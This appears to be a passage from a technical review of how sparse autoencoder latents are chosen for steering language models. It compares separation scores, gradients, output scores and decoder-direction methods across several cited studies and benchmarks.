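The argument about later layers doesn't apply when the labels come from the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly, because the later layers then affect the labels. Guo and colleagues' proof covers this case too. Its main idea works with only two prompts and activations of two numbers each:

1. The activations are $(0,0)$ on one prompt and $(1,0)$ on the other. A latent that is active when the first number is positive separates the prompts.
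2. The output is $h_1 + t\,h_2$, where $t$ is unknown. Since $h_2$ is zero on both prompts, the outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the value of $t$.
3. The latent's decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so steering by one unit changes the output by $0.6 + 0.8t$.
4. If $t = 0$, steering raises the output by 0.6. If $t = -0.75$ it has no effect, and if $t = -2$ it lowers the output by 1.

The recorded activations, outputs and labels are the same in all three cases, so any score computed from them is also the same. This includes $F$, which uses only the activations and labels, although Guo and colleagues do not mention it by name.

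In general, the recorded data place no limit on the first-order effect of an average edit that points outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. Guo and colleagues checked how often this happens by grouping prompts with the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so the exact percentage depends partly on the study's design.

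The proof allows the later layers to compute any function from a broad class, but a trained model computes one particular function. Separation scores might therefore still correlate with effects in practice, though only experiments can measure how strongly.

### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, completing a pattern from examples, and adding and subtracting numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 others to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task.

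One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents with FDFI, which estimates how much each latent helps predict the output while allowing for correlations between latents. Ablating the first-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their main results, using a rule that favoured cases where the gradient did better than FDFI, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

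For the main comparison they needed a prediction of how much the output would change, which a ranking doesn't provide. They therefore fitted a linear probe, a straight line relating the output to the size of the model's activation along the latent's decoder direction at the last token. The slope of this line is the change that the recorded data would suggest for one unit of steering. The table compares the probe with the gradient. The last two columns cover ablations of single latents that had a nonzero effect:

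| Model | First-order effect as a share of probe slope (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe gets the sign right only 17–35% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing, because it predicts no change from ablating many of the latents, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. It makes this prediction for latents that are active only on earlier tokens, since it reads only the last one. Of the 548 combinations of latent and task with a non-negligible first-order effect, 213 involved a latent that was never active on the last token. In the 331 cases where the probe also predicted a non-negligible change, its sign matched the gradient's 66% of the time. The probe therefore carries some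 information about the direction of the change, but much less than the gradient does.

A score based on max pooling would not miss activity on earlier tokens. Probes that average over tokens missed much less of this activity but still overstated the first-order effects overall.

The gradient predicts the effect of weak steering more accurately than that of strong steering. For very small steps, its prediction matched the measured effect almost exactly, as the definition of a gradient implies. When each latent selected by FDFI was steered by its highest recorded activation, the gradient gave the correct sign for 95–98% of latents, depending on the model, but the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 4–24%. At five times that strength, it differed by more than half for 65–74%. Researchers who steer this strongly have to measure the effect directly.

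Ranking the candidate latents by gradient put the one with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe slope. All the candidates had already passed FDFI's selection.

The researchers then used several methods to select sets of up to ten latents per task, and ablated each set together on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger absolute effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by class-mean difference in most combinations, and larger average effects than FDFI's sets in three of the four models.

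The comparison did not include $F$. The result for correlation applies to $F$ only indirectly, because the output was a continuous log-probability rather than a two-class label. A larger absolute effect also isn't necessarily the desired one, because a latent that helps the model write any grammatical sentence could strongly affect the probability of "Turkish" without representing anything about Turkey.

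### Input latents and output latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input latents, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. The paper starts with the logit lens, which converts a latent's decoder direction into token scores the same way the model's final step converts activations. The latent is expected to promote the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

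A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are among these 20. To find its output score, the researchers strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the increase in

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, $r$ is that token's rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Since $P$ is close to zero before steering, one forward pass per latent is enough.

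The researchers scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few scored high on both. One latent in layer 8, which was most active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent passage about a girl's hair.

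$F$ does not distinguish these two kinds of latent. The "primary" latent would separate texts containing that word from other texts. A latent active just before the word "hair" could have an input score of zero and, with max pooling, still separate texts that mention hair. This may be one reason why some latents with high separation scores steer poorly, as Ma and colleagues found when they amplified three top-ranked reasoning latents.

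Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents and raised the average number of promoted tokens in a 20-token passage from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Part of this gain follows from the method, because the output score and the count of promoted tokens use the same list of 20 tokens.

*AxBench* provides a more independent test. A language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

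Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the benchmark's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but the gains over their own unfiltered run were 86% and 21%. The dataset pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent apparently removes its concept from the average. The filtered score may therefore cover easier concepts than the scores of competing methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 on the full set.

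Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of single latents. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well a language model could describe each SAE's latents and predict which texts activate them. They then used *AxBench* ratings to measure how well the latents steered. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with more predictable latents is better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with more than about 500 active latents per token.

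They also proposed selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. They report that this improved steering scores by 52.5% over selection by output score. But for each SAE, they tried several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best, which may have inflated the gain. Among the selected latents, predictability no longer correlated with steering.

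### Split latents and nearby directions

Two studies use the SAE's decoder directions to choose latents for steering. Unlike gradients and output scores, these directions are available without running the model.

Liu and colleagues argue that splitting can leave useful latents low in a ranking. They trained linear probes for positive and negative sentiment and compared their directions with the decoder directions of the ranked latents. Similarity fell quickly down the ranking, but several low-ranked latents were still close to a probe direction.

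Their method, NIFS, keeps the top-ranked latents and adds others whose decoder directions are similar to theirs. It weights each added latent's contribution to the steering vector by its similarity to the closest top-ranked latent. The researchers applied NIFS to the four criteria they had compared, on the same two models and three tasks. The average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median about 1.2). The largest gain came from adding neighbours to the mean-difference ranking on Llama-2-7B, which raised the rate of less toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3%.

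These results support adding similar latents to a set, but they don't show that any particular low-ranked latent steers well alone. NIFS draws the added latents from an extended list of top-ranked latents, so it would still leave out a latent near the bottom of the whole dictionary. SDCV's steering gains come from vectors that combine many latents, so they don't show how well any one latent steers either.

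*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decoder directions predict how strongly a single latent must be amplified to change the model's behaviour. For each latent, it measured the smallest tested strength that raised the model's rate of refusing harmful requests by 10 percentage points. Latents with many similar neighbours generally needed less amplification. The rank correlation between the required strength and average similarity to the 50 nearest directions was $-0.55$ in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, $-0.29$ in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and about $-0.2$ in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

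The relationship helps to rank latents but not to choose a steering strength, because a regression explained almost none of the variation in the strength needed on held-out latents. The researchers' explanation is that adding one direction also pushes the model along similar directions, some of which promote the same behaviour. If so, latents that need less strength may also be less specific. The researchers left side effects for later work.

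Khan and colleagues used a separation score to select the 300 latents whose firing rates differed most between harmful requests and neutral text, then removed those that failed a test similar to the output score. In Llama-3.1-8B all 300 passed, but in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B only 75 did. A separation score can therefore predict influence on the output much better for some models and SAEs than for others.

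### Separation scores for detection and shortlisting

A latent doesn't need to affect the output to be useful for detection. A monitor like NExT-Guard only reads activations, so a latent that later layers don't use can still reliably indicate unsafe text. Precision and recall on new texts measure this reliability, and a latent that fails to steer the model may score well on both.

Separation can also be combined with a measure of effect. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, tested how well SAEs can remove a concept from a linear classifier that reads the model's activations. If $P$ is the classifier's weight vector, they score a latent by

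$$I = (d^\top P)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Each latent's score $I$ is the product of the classifier's gradient along the latent's decoder direction and the latent's mean difference. The mean difference is included to filter out latents that are equally active with and without the concept. When the classifier reads the SAE's output directly, the scores of all latents add up to the gap between the classifier's average outputs on the sets with and without the concept, so each $I$ is that latent's share of the gap.

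$F$ could not replace the mean difference in this formula. Latents A and D from the earlier tables have the same $F$, but A is ten times as strong. If $d^\top P$ is 0.5 for both, A contributes 0.85 to the gap and D only 0.085. A latent with a large mean difference can still contribute little to the gap if its direction barely affects the classifier. The strong but unselective latent B, with a mean difference of 4, would contribute 2.0 if $d^\top P$ were 0.5 but only 0.04 if it were 0.01.

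Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They ablated the latents with the highest scores for gender and tested the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. Its accuracy improved for both models they tried, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The experiment compared SAEs rather than selection scores, so it doesn't show how much the mean difference contributed. It also measured the output of an added classifier, and a latent that changes a classifier's answer may have little effect on what the model writes.

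To change the model's own output, a researcher could shortlist latents by $F$, estimate their effects with gradients, and then run the actual intervention on new prompts at the intended strength. The shortlist may leave out useful latents, such as those in Morise's safety experiment that fired at similar rates on harmful and harmless responses. One backward pass per prompt estimates the effects of every latent in the dictionary, so the researcher can also start with gradients and then use $F$ to check which influential latents are related to the concept.
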